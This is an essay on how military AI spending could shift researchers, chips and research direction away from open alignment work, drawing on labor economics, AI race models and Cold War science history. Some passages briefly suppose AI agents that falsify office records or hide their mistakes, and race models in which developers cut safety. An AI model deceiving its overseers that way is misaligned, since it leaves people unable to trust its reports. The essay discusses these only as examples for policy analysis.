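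The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the delay with a "cobweb" model. When demand for engineers jumps, almost no new ones are available for about four years, so pay rises sharply. The higher pay attracts more students than the market can absorb at that salary. When they graduate, pay falls and talk of a glut begins, which discourages the next group of students. The swings are smaller if students think ahead or if employers can hire from abroad, since the number of immigrant engineers can change within about a year.

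The response can be strong, as it was in petroleum engineering. Oil prices and starting salaries rose in the early 2000s, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates from American universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Almost all of the increase came from US students. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, a broader study of American engineers, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) also found that enrollment was very sensitive to career prospects.

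Romer was more doubtful about the universities. American universities awarded the same number of undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 as in 1981, and computer science degrees showed no strong trend during the personal computer boom. He suspected that universities protected the size of other departments by making science degrees harder to finish. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Foreign students filled much of the gap. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year by American universities doubled for noncitizens, from about 4,500 to 9,000, and rose for citizens from about 8,000 to 10,000.

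For AI research, the delay is probably longer than four years where a job requires a doctorate, and shorter where a good software engineer can retrain. Immigration helps military employers less directly, because US security clearances generally go only to citizens, but a foreign researcher could fill the university post of an American who left for classified work. Students may respond to more than pay. Computer science enrollment has recently fallen while engineering enrollment has risen, according to EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*.

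A group doing open alignment research would face the highest salaries in the first years of rearmament. If the defense budget then leveled off as new graduates arrived, the group might be able to hire people whom the boom had drawn into the field.

### The same model for chips

For chips, the price of computing plays the role that pay plays for researchers. When factories are full, output can hardly grow for a year or two. Suppose the military orders 2% of a year's output of AI chips and *h* is again 0.8. While supply is fixed and *e* is zero, the price rises by 2.5% and civilian buyers get 2% fewer chips. Once manufacturers can expand and *e* reaches 3.2, the same order raises the price by only 0.5% and leaves civilian buyers with 0.4% fewer chips. These figures are also illustrative.

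Romer acknowledged that public money could increase research even with the same number of scientists by buying them more computers, as long as manufacturers could easily supply the machines. This would not have helped much in the 1990s, when equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending. Compute is a much larger share of the cost of AI research, so a shortage or expansion of the chip supply can affect research more. A safety group that spends 70% of its grant on salaries and 30% on compute could do about 7% less work with the same grant if salaries rose by 10% and compute prices by 2.5%.

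Chipmakers may also ration chips instead of raising prices, so a shortage can delay a university's order while the published price hardly changes. But a factory built to meet military demand can keep making chips for everyone after it fills the military's order.

### Which research becomes profitable

Even if the number of researchers stayed the same, military demand could change what they work on. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that steer innovation. The market size effect favors technologies that many buyers can use or that work with abundant resources. The price effect favors technologies that make better use of scarce resources, because the goods those resources produce sell for more.

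Suppose a company has one team of safety specialists. The team could develop a method for detecting AI agents that falsify office records, which would earn $12 million, or a method for testing drones in fog, which would earn $5 million. The company chooses the first method. If the military then buys thousands of drones and the second method becomes worth $15 million, the company will move the team to drones. It will still employ the same number of safety specialists, but they will work on assurance instead of alignment research.

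The price effect could partly offset the shortage of researchers. When researchers become expensive, companies can earn more from tools that let one person do the work of several, including AI systems that run experiments. Safety groups could also use these tools if they could afford the compute.

Acemoglu's theory is about profit-seeking firms, but much open alignment research has no customer. Demand affects that research less directly, through the jobs students expect to find and the topics funders support. Rearmament would steer research toward alignment only if military buyers were willing to pay for it, for example because they wanted agents they could trust without constant supervision.

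### What secrecy does to spillovers

Economists usually justify public research funding by saying that companies invest too little in work that benefits others. Gans and Murray, in *Funding Scientific Knowledge*, discuss a second justification, which is that publicly funded researchers disclose their results, so later researchers can build on them. Supporters of the public effort to sequence the human genome used this argument against Celera, a company that tightly controlled its genome data. Classified research can fill a funding gap, but it does not provide the benefits of disclosure.

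In the scarcity model, secret defense work can shrink open research even as the total number of researchers grows. Suppose all 1,000 civilian researchers publish their work and all 100 new defense jobs are secret. With slow supply, the number of researchers rises to 1,020 but the number who publish falls to 920. With fast supply, the number who publish still falls, to 980. To prevent this decline, at least *h* / (*e* + *h*) of the new defense jobs must allow publication, which is 80% with slow supply and 20% with fast supply. The required share is lower if many of the displaced researchers worked for companies that did not publish. If only half of them would have published, it is 40% with slow supply and 10% with fast supply.

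### Racing to the Precipice

Military competition could also lead developers to use more or less of the available safety research. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the safety level that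 is best for itself given what the others do.

In the simplest case, no team knows any capabilities, including its own, so each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *k*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds *x* to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of *x*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

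*sk* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*kn*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own safety cuts, but a small lead is just as valuable. If μ and enmity are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

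The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the risk of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its gap to the second team. It can be careful if the gap is wide, but if the gap is narrow it has to cut safety until the second team no longer gains by cutting further. However, public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the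 risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

In this model, rearmament could raise the risk by adding national programs or increasing enmity. Secrecy about capabilities could lower the risk, though it also blocks spillovers. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can interfere with building the trust teams need to agree on safer behavior. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

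The model leaves out many reasons for caution. For example, each team chooses only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The leader can race to a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pause until either that research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes related work in which hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain. This is nearly the opposite of the older result that not knowing capabilities is safest.

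Safety can also help a developer compete. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes safety-related costs in each firm's profits, so a firm has its own reason to invest in safety. This argument is stronger for assurance than for alignment research, because a drone that crashes in fog loses its maker a contract, while an agent that hides its mistakes may continue to sell.

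Some later work supports parts of the race model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game has much lower stakes than a military program, so this is evidence about how people respond to competition rather than about how likely a disaster is.

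Models of races between countries give more conditional results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that countries compete less when they learn that they are far apart in military technology, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

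Better alignment research may not reduce the danger of a race as much as it improves the technology's safety, because competitors may respond by deploying the technology sooner or taking more risks elsewhere. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also examines this effect.

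## Statistical studies of military research spending

Governments do not give out research money at random, so simply comparing funded and unfunded companies can mislead. The money looks more effective than it was if it went to an industry whose companies were about to spend more on research anyway, and less effective if it went to an industry in decline. Economists can get around this problem by studying defense budgets, because wars, elections and terrorist attacks change those budgets for reasons largely unrelated to companies' research plans.

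### Private research in industries and firms

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used this idea to study 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009. They wanted to know whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research after the government pays for more research in their industry. To isolate the changes in public funding that came from defense decisions, they used an instrument. This is a variable that moves public funding but should affect companies' own research in no other way. Their instrument is the amount of defense research money that each industry could have expected, and they calculated and used it as follows:

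1. Take a country's total defense research budget for a given year.
2. Estimate each industry's share of it. Only the United States and France had figures by industry, so the estimate is a weighted average of the American and French shares from the year before. The more a country's patents resemble those of one of the two, the more weight that one gets.
3. Multiply the total by the share. The result leaves out any decision by the country's own government to favor a particular industry.
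4. Measure how far actual public funding moves with this prediction, and use only that movement to explain what companies spend on research a year later.

Suppose the United States raises its defense research budget by 20% after a terrorist attack and Germany does not. If American aerospace companies then increase their own research spending faster than German ones, and the usual difference between them and each country's trend explain only part of the gap, the method attributes the rest to public funding.

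Moretti and colleagues found that when public funding for research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' research spending from their own funds rose by about 5% the next year. This effect is called crowding in.

This result is for a 10% rise in total public funding, so it overstates the effect of a 10% rise in defense research during rearmament. Most industries get much of their public money from civilian agencies, so a 10% rise in predicted defense research increased total public funding by only about 1%, which in turn raised private research by about 0.5%. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the 52% growth in American defense research between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks, raised public funding of business research by 4.8% and private research by 2.5%.

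The effect is larger in industries that depend on the military. American aerospace companies received $3.0 billion for defense research in 2002, about 70% of their public research funding. Moretti and colleagues estimated that without this funding the companies would have spent $1.9 billion less of their own money on research, or about 64 cents less for each defense dollar.

The 95% confidence interval for the 5% figure runs from about 1% to 9%, and the central estimate varies between 4.8% and 7.8% depending on the controls. Most of the variation in the instrument is between countries and years rather than between industries, so the method cannot fully rule out the effects of other national changes that coincided with a defense buildup. A new government might, for example, raise defense spending and cut business taxes in the same year. Moretti and colleagues added controls for business taxes,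 research tax credits and the governing party's politics, and the estimate barely changed.

A defense buildup can also lead companies to expect future orders, and an aircraft company might do more research to win them even if it received no research funding. Moretti and colleagues tested this and found that military spending on wages and on equipment, excluding research, did not predict companies' research spending. They concluded that research funding was the more likely cause, though they could not rule out some effect of expected orders.

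Moretti and colleagues also used a French government survey of the defense research money each firm received between 1980 and 2015, which let them compare about 12,500 firms before and after their funding changed. A 10% increase in a firm's public research funding raised its own research spending by 1.2%. Private research budgets are much larger than public subsidies, so this comes to €0.85 of private money for each additional public euro. But the confidence interval for the firm-level estimate includes zero, and the evidence from whole French industries is stronger.

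The survey also shows that little of this money went to companies like those that now build AI. Defense accounted for €57 billion of the €87 billion that the French state paid the firms in the sample, and more than half of the defense money went to aerospace, rail and shipbuilding. Only 115 of the roughly 7,500 software and data firms received any defense research money in 36 years.

On European rearmament, Moretti and colleagues calculated that private research spending in France would rise 10.3% if the country raised its defense research spending to the American share of national income, more than doubling it. But the coefficients they used for the American buildup after 2001 imply an increase of about 6%. For Germany, they calculated a 72% increase, assuming a ninefold increase in defense research spending. The estimate behind that figure is based on ordinary year-to-year changes, which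 are a poor guide to a change that large.

### Evidence from US states

When the national budget for defense research rises, some states gain much more than others. California's share of the growth is far larger than Michigan's, for example, and such differences have been stable for decades. In *Does mission-oriented funding stimulate private R&D?*, Pallante, Russo and Roventini used this pattern as their instrument. They estimated how strongly each state's military research funding responds to the national total, then compared private research in states with strong and weak responses. Their data cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1968 to 2017.

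Pallante and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a state's military research funding raised private research there by 1.1% to 1.4% over four or five years, but their main estimates showed no significant effect over two or three years. They suggested that the effect is delayed because companies take time to adjust their research budgets and defense research projects often last three to five years. The result weakened somewhat when they accounted for the Pentagon's purchases of finished equipment, which tend to go to the same states as the research funding.

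The state estimate measures the response to defense funding alone, so it is not directly comparable with the much larger 5% for OECD industries. When Moretti and colleagues used defense funding alone for French industries, they found a response of 1.5%, close to the American figure. The table shows each estimate with the confidence interval implied by its standard error.

| Data | What rises by 10% | Rise in private research | 95% confidence interval |
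|---|---|---|---|
| OECD industries, 1987–2009 (Moretti and colleagues) | All public research funding | 5.2% | 1.2% to 9.2% |
| French industries, 1980–2015 (Moretti and colleagues) | Defense research funding | 1.5% | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| French firms, 1980–2015 (Moretti and colleagues) | All public research funding | 1.2% | −0.2% to 2.5% |
| French firms, 1980–2015 (Moretti and colleagues) | Defense research funding | 3.7% | −0.5% to 8.0% |
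| US states, 1968–2017, over five years (Pallante and colleagues) | Defense research funding | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Pallante and colleagues argued that the effect on the whole country is probably larger than their estimate, because part of a state's gain goes to other states. But their estimate could also be too high. If a contractor in California hires 100 engineers from Ohio, private research may rise in California and fall in Ohio. A comparison of the two states would then show a large benefit from military money even though the country had gained nothing overall.

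### More researchers or better-paid ones

Goolsbee's finding that defense buildups raised scientists' pay suggests some of the extra private spending might buy no extra research, so Moretti and colleagues also looked at jobs and wages. In the OECD data, industries that received more public money employed noticeably more research workers, and wages rose less than employment. In France, research employment grew about as fast as research spending.

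The evidence on jobs and wages is weaker than the evidence on spending. Most of it is correlational, so it can't separate the effect of the funding from the reasons the government gave it. When Moretti and colleagues used their instrument, the estimates for the OECD and for individual French firms were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Only the estimates for French industries showed the same pattern as the correlations.

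The state data contain no count of private research workers, so Pallante and colleagues looked at employment in whole occupations and industries between 1998 and 2018. A 10% increase in military research funding raised the number of engineers by 0.5% to 0.7%. Employment also grew by up to 1% in two industries that do much of the Pentagon's research, electronics manufacturing and transportation equipment. Pallante and colleagues found no sizable effect on computer occupations, the group closest to AI research.

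These results do not necessarily contradict Goolsbee. An industry in one country can hire from other industries and from abroad, so its supply of researchers may be flexible even when the world's supply is not. Goolsbee studied specialties such as aeronautical engineering, for which few outsiders had the training. AI research may be similar, in which case its supply of researchers would be less flexible than the employment figures from French industry suggest.

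### Effects in other countries

Public research in one country could give foreign companies ideas to build on, or it could discourage them because they might decide they cannot catch up. Moretti and colleagues found that private research rose when the governments of similar countries spent more on the same industry. A 10% increase in other governments' funding raised private research by 1.5% when the researchers gave more weight to countries with similar incomes, and by 9.1% when they gave more weight to countries with similar patents. But private research in one country had either no effect or a negative effect on companies elsewhere.

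Moretti and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because governments may require the researchers they fund to publish, and because they tend to fund more basic work. Neither reason applies well to a classified weapons program. The foreign funding in this part of the study also includes civilian research, and Moretti and colleagues did not use their defense instrument for it. The result is therefore good evidence that publicly funded research crosses borders, but much weaker evidence that military research does.

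### Two crash programs

The industry and state studies follow private spending for one to five years. Two large American programs allow a longer view.

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on urgent military problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions that came from its contracts and studied how the places that did the work developed afterward. Clusters of technology companies formed across the country, with more new high-tech firms and more high-tech jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mostly to agglomeration, the tendency of companies and skilled workers to gather where others in their field already are. According to Pallante and colleagues, the wartime program also changed which technologies American inventors patented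 after the war.

The space race had less impressive economic effects. NASA is a civilian agency, but rivalry with the Soviet Union determined its budget in the 1960s much as it determined the Pentagon's. To estimate NASA's effect on the economy, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) had to separate places that grew because of NASA's money from places that NASA chose because they were already growing. It used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space research to identify the technologies a space program needed, and American patents to identify which industries in which counties had worked on them before the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957.

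Kantor said in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the paper, that employment, output and capital in the favored industries grew by some 35 to 50% relative to others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. The companies grew but had not become more productive by 1992, when the data end. Kantor's explanation was that the moon program combined existing ideas in a great feat of engineering and did little to produce new knowledge.

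Kantor and Whalley (2023), an earlier version of *Moonshot*, called the program's economic effects "meaningful," but the published abstract calls them "only modest."

The two programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Wartime contracts went to many fields and regions when the United States had little public research funding, while NASA concentrated on one goal. Military AI spending in the 2027 request looks more like the moon program, since most of it would pay for prototypes, drones and data centers. If Kantor is right about why the moon program had so few spillovers, large contracts to build autonomous weapons from existing AI methods would help contractors grow without adding much to general knowledge of AI.

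### Productivity over fifteen years

Comparisons between industries or counties miss any benefit that reaches the whole country equally. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoided this problem by studying the American economy as a whole from 1948 to 2021. They collected the research appropriations of five agencies (the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation) and identified 257 large changes. They read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each change. They dropped 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as a stimulus package in a recession, and tracked what followed the others for up to 15 years.

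Fieldhouse and Mertens found a large benefit from civilian research. When a change in nondefense appropriations raised the stock of government-funded research by 1%, business productivity (the output that companies get from a given amount of labor and capital) was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. There was no gain at first, and the effect became clear only after about eight years. They estimate the return on nondefense research at 140 to 210%, and they credit it with at least a fifth of American productivity growth since World War II.

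Fieldhouse and Mertens found a lasting productivity gain from nondefense research but not from defense research. In their main estimates, productivity rose between the second and eighth years after a defense increase, then fell back. After nondefense increases, they also found more working researchers within three to eight years and over 1% more new doctorates in science and engineering after about ten years. They found no consistent pattern of this kind after defense increases.

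Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the effects of defense and nondefense research together. They found that a 1% increase in the total stock of government research raised productivity by 0.10% if the increase was nondefense and lowered it by 0.01% if it was defense. But the defense estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.22% to 0.39%, so defense research could be as productive as nondefense research, or more so. Fieldhouse and Mertens also note that the benefits of defense research might take longer than 15 years to appear.

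Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as nondefense, and when they used only its appropriations, they still found that national productivity rose by about 0.2%. Kantor and Whalley compared manufacturing in different counties and found no productivity gain from NASA's spending. Both could be right if the benefits of space research spread over the whole country or to industries outside manufacturing, because the county comparison would not detect them. But few changes in NASA's budget were large, and the national estimate may also reflect other events of the 1960s.

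### How crowding in can leave productivity unchanged

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that defense research crowds in private research at first. For each dollar of new defense research after an increase in defense appropriations, the stock of private research rose by up to 85 cents, peaking after about five years. It then declined, and by the end of the period it was as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues measured private research one year after the funding, and Pallante and colleagues measured it over at most five years, so both studies would have missed the later decline.

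Private research spending is also a cost, and what it produces depends on the kind of work. At the peak of a typical defense increase, 66 cents of each additional dollar went to development, most of it at companies. After a nondefense increase, 32 cents went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research, and the basic research funding lasted longest. A company that spends its own money to improve a missile guidance system adds to private research, but the work may be of no use to other companies, especially if it is secret. Each dollar of nondefense research led to at most 20 cents of additional private research, far less than a dollar of defense research did, but it raised productivity more.

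The two groups of economists are closer on productivity than their headline results suggest. Moretti and colleagues estimated that the defense buildup after 2001 raised annual American productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points.

Past increases in defense research are also an uncertain guide to the present because civilian research usually grew alongside them. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each dollar added to the stock of defense research was followed by up to 93 cents more in nondefense research. After the Soviet satellite launch, for example, Congress paid for missiles and also created NASA. A later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), showed that in recent deficit-reduction efforts, cuts to research funding fell mostly on defense, while Congress largely spared civilian research or increased it. The White House proposed the reverse for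 2027. Fieldhouse and Mertens warned that cuts aimed at civilian research could harm productivity more than those earlier rounds did.

Some of the benefits that economists have attributed to military buildups may therefore have come from the civilian research that accompanied them. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) found that military spending raises long-run output and productivity because it shifts the government's budget toward research. Antolin-Diaz and Surico did not separate defense research from civilian research. Their result is stronger evidence for gains from a rearmament that raises all public research, as in the early Cold War, than from one that pays for prototypes while civilian science shrinks.

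### Losses that the data would miss

These data mostly predate large AI models. The OECD figures end in 2009 and the French ones in 2015, so neither covers the European rearmament since 2022. For readers interested in alignment research, the economists' choice of what to count is a more serious problem than the age of the data.

Moretti and colleagues counted research that companies perform, as did Pallante and colleagues. If a defense contractor hired an alignment researcher from a university, neither study's results would include the university's loss, and the contractor's new project could appear as a gain. A dollar that a frontier lab spent on alignment research would count the same as a dollar spent on advertising software. Patents are not a much better measure, because researchers who publish a new way to test AI systems usually have no reason to patent it. Productivity figures would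 reflect safety research only if it made companies produce more.

Averages also combine very different contracts. Moretti and colleagues cite a study by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong (2021) of "bottom-up" reforms to the Air Force's research awards for small companies. A company that can propose its own technology is more likely to develop something it can also sell to civilians, so it has more reason to add its own money than a company that has to build a component to the Air Force's specification. An estimate for defense research as a whole cannot show which kind of contract a new AI program resembles.

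Comparing funded with unfunded companies can even make an overall loss in private research look like a gain. Suppose the military funds 10 of 110 equally large software companies. The 10 hire engineers from the other 100 and increase their research by 5%, while the other 100 each do 2% less. The 7-percentage-point gap looks like strong crowding in, but total private research has fallen by about 1.4%. Moretti and colleagues reduced this problem by also studying whole industries, which include the companies that lose staff, but they could still miss losses in other industries.

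Fieldhouse and Mertens used national totals, which include both winners and losers, and this is a good reason to take the later decline in private research seriously. But open alignment research is such a small field that it could lose half its people to military projects without visibly changing any of the figures these economists studied.

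## Cold War funding and the direction of physics and computer science

Historians can use notebooks, contracts and letters to reconstruct which questions scientists chose to study, information that figures on spending, patents and productivity leave out. They have done this most thoroughly for American physics and computer science after 1945, when the armed forces paid for much of the advanced work in both fields. A physicist on a Navy contract in 1955 was in roughly the same position as an alignment researcher on a defense grant today, pursuing his own subject for a sponsor with other purposes.

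### The military's share

The federal government paid for 65% of American research and development in 1960, according to an essay on scientists and the military in The Point. Funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years that began just before the Second World War, according to figures that the historian Paul Forman compiled and Kaiser (2020) presented in a lecture at MIT. Defense agencies supplied 96% of this funding in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Forman counted the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency because it ran the nuclear weapons complex. The defense share rose even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation in 1950 to support research without a military purpose.

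Electronics and computing also relied on government funding. The Pentagon funded a third of American industry's research and development in the 1950s, according to a book by Audra Wolfe described in Physics Today. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that federal agencies supplied the vast majority of funding for university computing research and paid to develop most of the country's early digital computers.

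Defense funding paid for training as well as machines. After the war, the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in other fields. Part of the push to train more scientists came from a misleading comparison with the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT studied how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union trained. Their data suggested that it produced two to three times as many graduates in engineering and applied science as the United States, but only if one included part-time correspondence students and ignored differences in what the students learned. Both men warned against reading the numbers that way. Officials and newspapers repeated the ratio anyway, and more insistently after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The number of physics doctorates rose sharply again, peaked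 around 1970 and then fell more steeply than in any other field. The historian David Kaiser compares this rise and fall to a speculative bubble.

### Forman and Kevles

In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman argued that military money had turned American physics toward techniques and devices useful for weapons. He held that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*). A physicist might choose to work on microwaves without being ordered to, and think of it as pure science, if his laboratory already had surplus radar equipment, a sponsor was ready to pay for the experiments, and students could expect jobs afterward.

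In his 1990 reply, *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he described the result as growth and diversification. Particle physics, which had no obvious military use, flourished alongside the branches of electronics that the armed forces needed. According to Wang, Kevles believed that most physicists welcomed this and were not at all unhappy about contributing to national security. He also doubted that physics had a purer path to be diverted from.

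Forman and Kevles could accept the same budget figures and still disagree, because they had different alternatives to military funding in mind. Forman's criticism is strongest if physics could have received the same money from a nonmilitary sponsor. Kevles's reply is more persuasive if the realistic alternative was a much smaller field, funded by patrons with their own aims.

Wang tested the argument on the two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford. The Office of Naval Research had already paid for four smaller machines there, and Robert Hofstadter used one of them for electron-scattering experiments before winning a Nobel Prize in 1961. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build the large one. Their proposal justified it almost entirely by its value to particle physics. They would have taken the money from any of the three, but privately preferred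 the Office of Naval Research, which tended to give universities more autonomy than the Atomic Energy Commission did. A military sponsor could therefore be less intrusive than a civilian one. But President Eisenhower presented the accelerator to the public as proof of American determination after Sputnik, so the physicists' freedom depended on the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

A third historian, Roger Geiger, thought Forman had exaggerated the harm. In his view, the interests of scientists and their patrons largely coincided until a funding crisis in the late 1960s. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, found partial support for this in plasma physics, the study of ionized gases. The United States kept research on magnetic fusion secret from 1951 to 1958. Fusion scientists were trying to build a reactor, but their machines kept failing, and they had to develop general theories of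 unstable plasmas to find out why. A Princeton group presented one widely applicable method at secret meetings in 1955 and published it three years later, a delay that would be long in a field moving as fast as AI.

### The maser and the laser

A maser amplifies microwaves by making excited atoms or molecules release their energy in step, and a laser does the same with light. Both belong to quantum electronics, the field Forman used to make his case. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) traces who paid for the early US work and why.

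Charles Townes and his colleagues built the first maser oscillator in 1954 at Columbia University, where the armed services funded the radiation laboratory. Early in 1957 an Air Force research officer suggested that Columbia's physicists try to extend the method to shorter wavelengths. That September Townes realized visible light might be easier to produce than infrared. He and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research center, published the theory openly in December 1958, and the Air Force quickly agreed to fund a laser project at Columbia.

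Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had similar ideas and took them to TRG, a small company funded mostly by military contracts. TRG asked ARPA, the Pentagon agency later renamed DARPA, for $300,000. ARPA had more money than it could easily spend and was interested in beam weapons, so it awarded $999,000 for a secret program.

Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories announced the first working laser in July 1960, and Hughes had paid for the project itself. By the end of the year, American scientists at Hughes, IBM, Bell Laboratories and other companies had built five kinds of laser, but the groups at Columbia and TRG had not yet built one.

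This seems to count against the view that the military directed the field, but company-funded research was not entirely independent of the military. Maiman had recently designed a maser for the Army, and the ruby in which he first saw signs of laser action was left over from maser experiments. He had also learned about his rivals' difficulties at a 1959 conference that Townes organized at the Navy's request. After the same conference, two IBM physicists dropped their other work to concentrate on lasers.

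The scientists also had their own reasons. Townes wanted a better instrument for spectroscopy, the study of matter through the radiation it absorbs and emits. Ali Javan and William Bennett at Bell Laboratories had to learn how helium atoms pass energy to neon atoms before their laser would work. Bromberg adds that trained scientists were so scarce in the 1950s that companies tried to attract them with higher pay and the freedom to choose their research.

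Military interest affected which subjects grew after 1960. In a 2015 article described in Physics Today, Benjamin Wilson argues that the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. Its founders moved easily between secret work for government contractors and open research at elite universities. Bromberg returned to the dispute in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), which follows the physicist Marlan Scully, who worked on military devices and the foundations of physics during the same years. Each kind of work helped the other.

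The history of the laser therefore supports Forman's account of how fields grew and Kevles's account of the freedom researchers had within them. A laser would probably have appeared around 1960 without ARPA's contract, since company laboratories built the first ones. Whether one would have appeared by then without the maser research and the network of laboratories that military money had supported for a decade is much less certain. Neither historian can say what physics the same people would have done without military funding.

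Later historians have mostly moved closer to Kevles's view. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, summarize newer work in which patronage made research possible without determining its results. In one military-funded project, social scientists interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This somewhat eases the concern that defense sponsors will get only the AI safety findings they like, although they can still decide which questions researchers study.

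### Laboratories and teaching at MIT and Stanford

Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) examines MIT and Stanford, with chapters on subjects including electronics, missile guidance, nuclear science and materials. By the 1950s, Leslie writes, MIT was "a university polarized around the military." According to Weisel's summary, Leslie concludes that military sponsors virtually directed Stanford's academic program and that their interests steered scientists away from areas that might have been more fruitful.

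Defense funding shaped research partly through hiring. Frederick Terman, who led engineering at Stanford and later became provost, built what he called "steeples," a few outstanding groups in fields such as electronics that could attract the best people and large outside contracts. Military laboratories also trained students. At MIT, Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for missiles and taught the subject to military officers. Students in such laboratories learned which problems counted as important from the projects under way there.

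Military funding for laboratories could also support research that nobody in the military had requested. In 1957 two mathematicians at MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, wanted to start a project on artificial intelligence. The director of the university's military-funded electronics laboratory agreed in conversation to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, according to the National Research Council, they would help supervise six mathematics graduate students the laboratory had agreed to support.

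By 1969 many students and professors objected to their universities' military contracts, and on March 4 they held a day of protest and debate about military research. Leslie quotes a reporter who thought the event at Stanford was "not much of a setback for the military-industrial complex." The universities had built departments and careers around the contracts, so giving them up would have been expensive.

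Leslie's evidence is strongest on how far a university can reorganize itself around one sponsor. It is weaker on what universities in general lost, because it comes from MIT and Stanford, which were among the institutions closest to the military. Colleges with few defense contracts might have had very different experiences.

### AI under ARPA

AI began as a civilian project at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, and companies paid for their own scientists to attend. The Air Force was already supporting related work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose program Logic Theorist could prove theorems in logic. IBM supported AI early on but lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report advised against investing in it broadly. When ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, there was little private AI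 research for its funding to displace.

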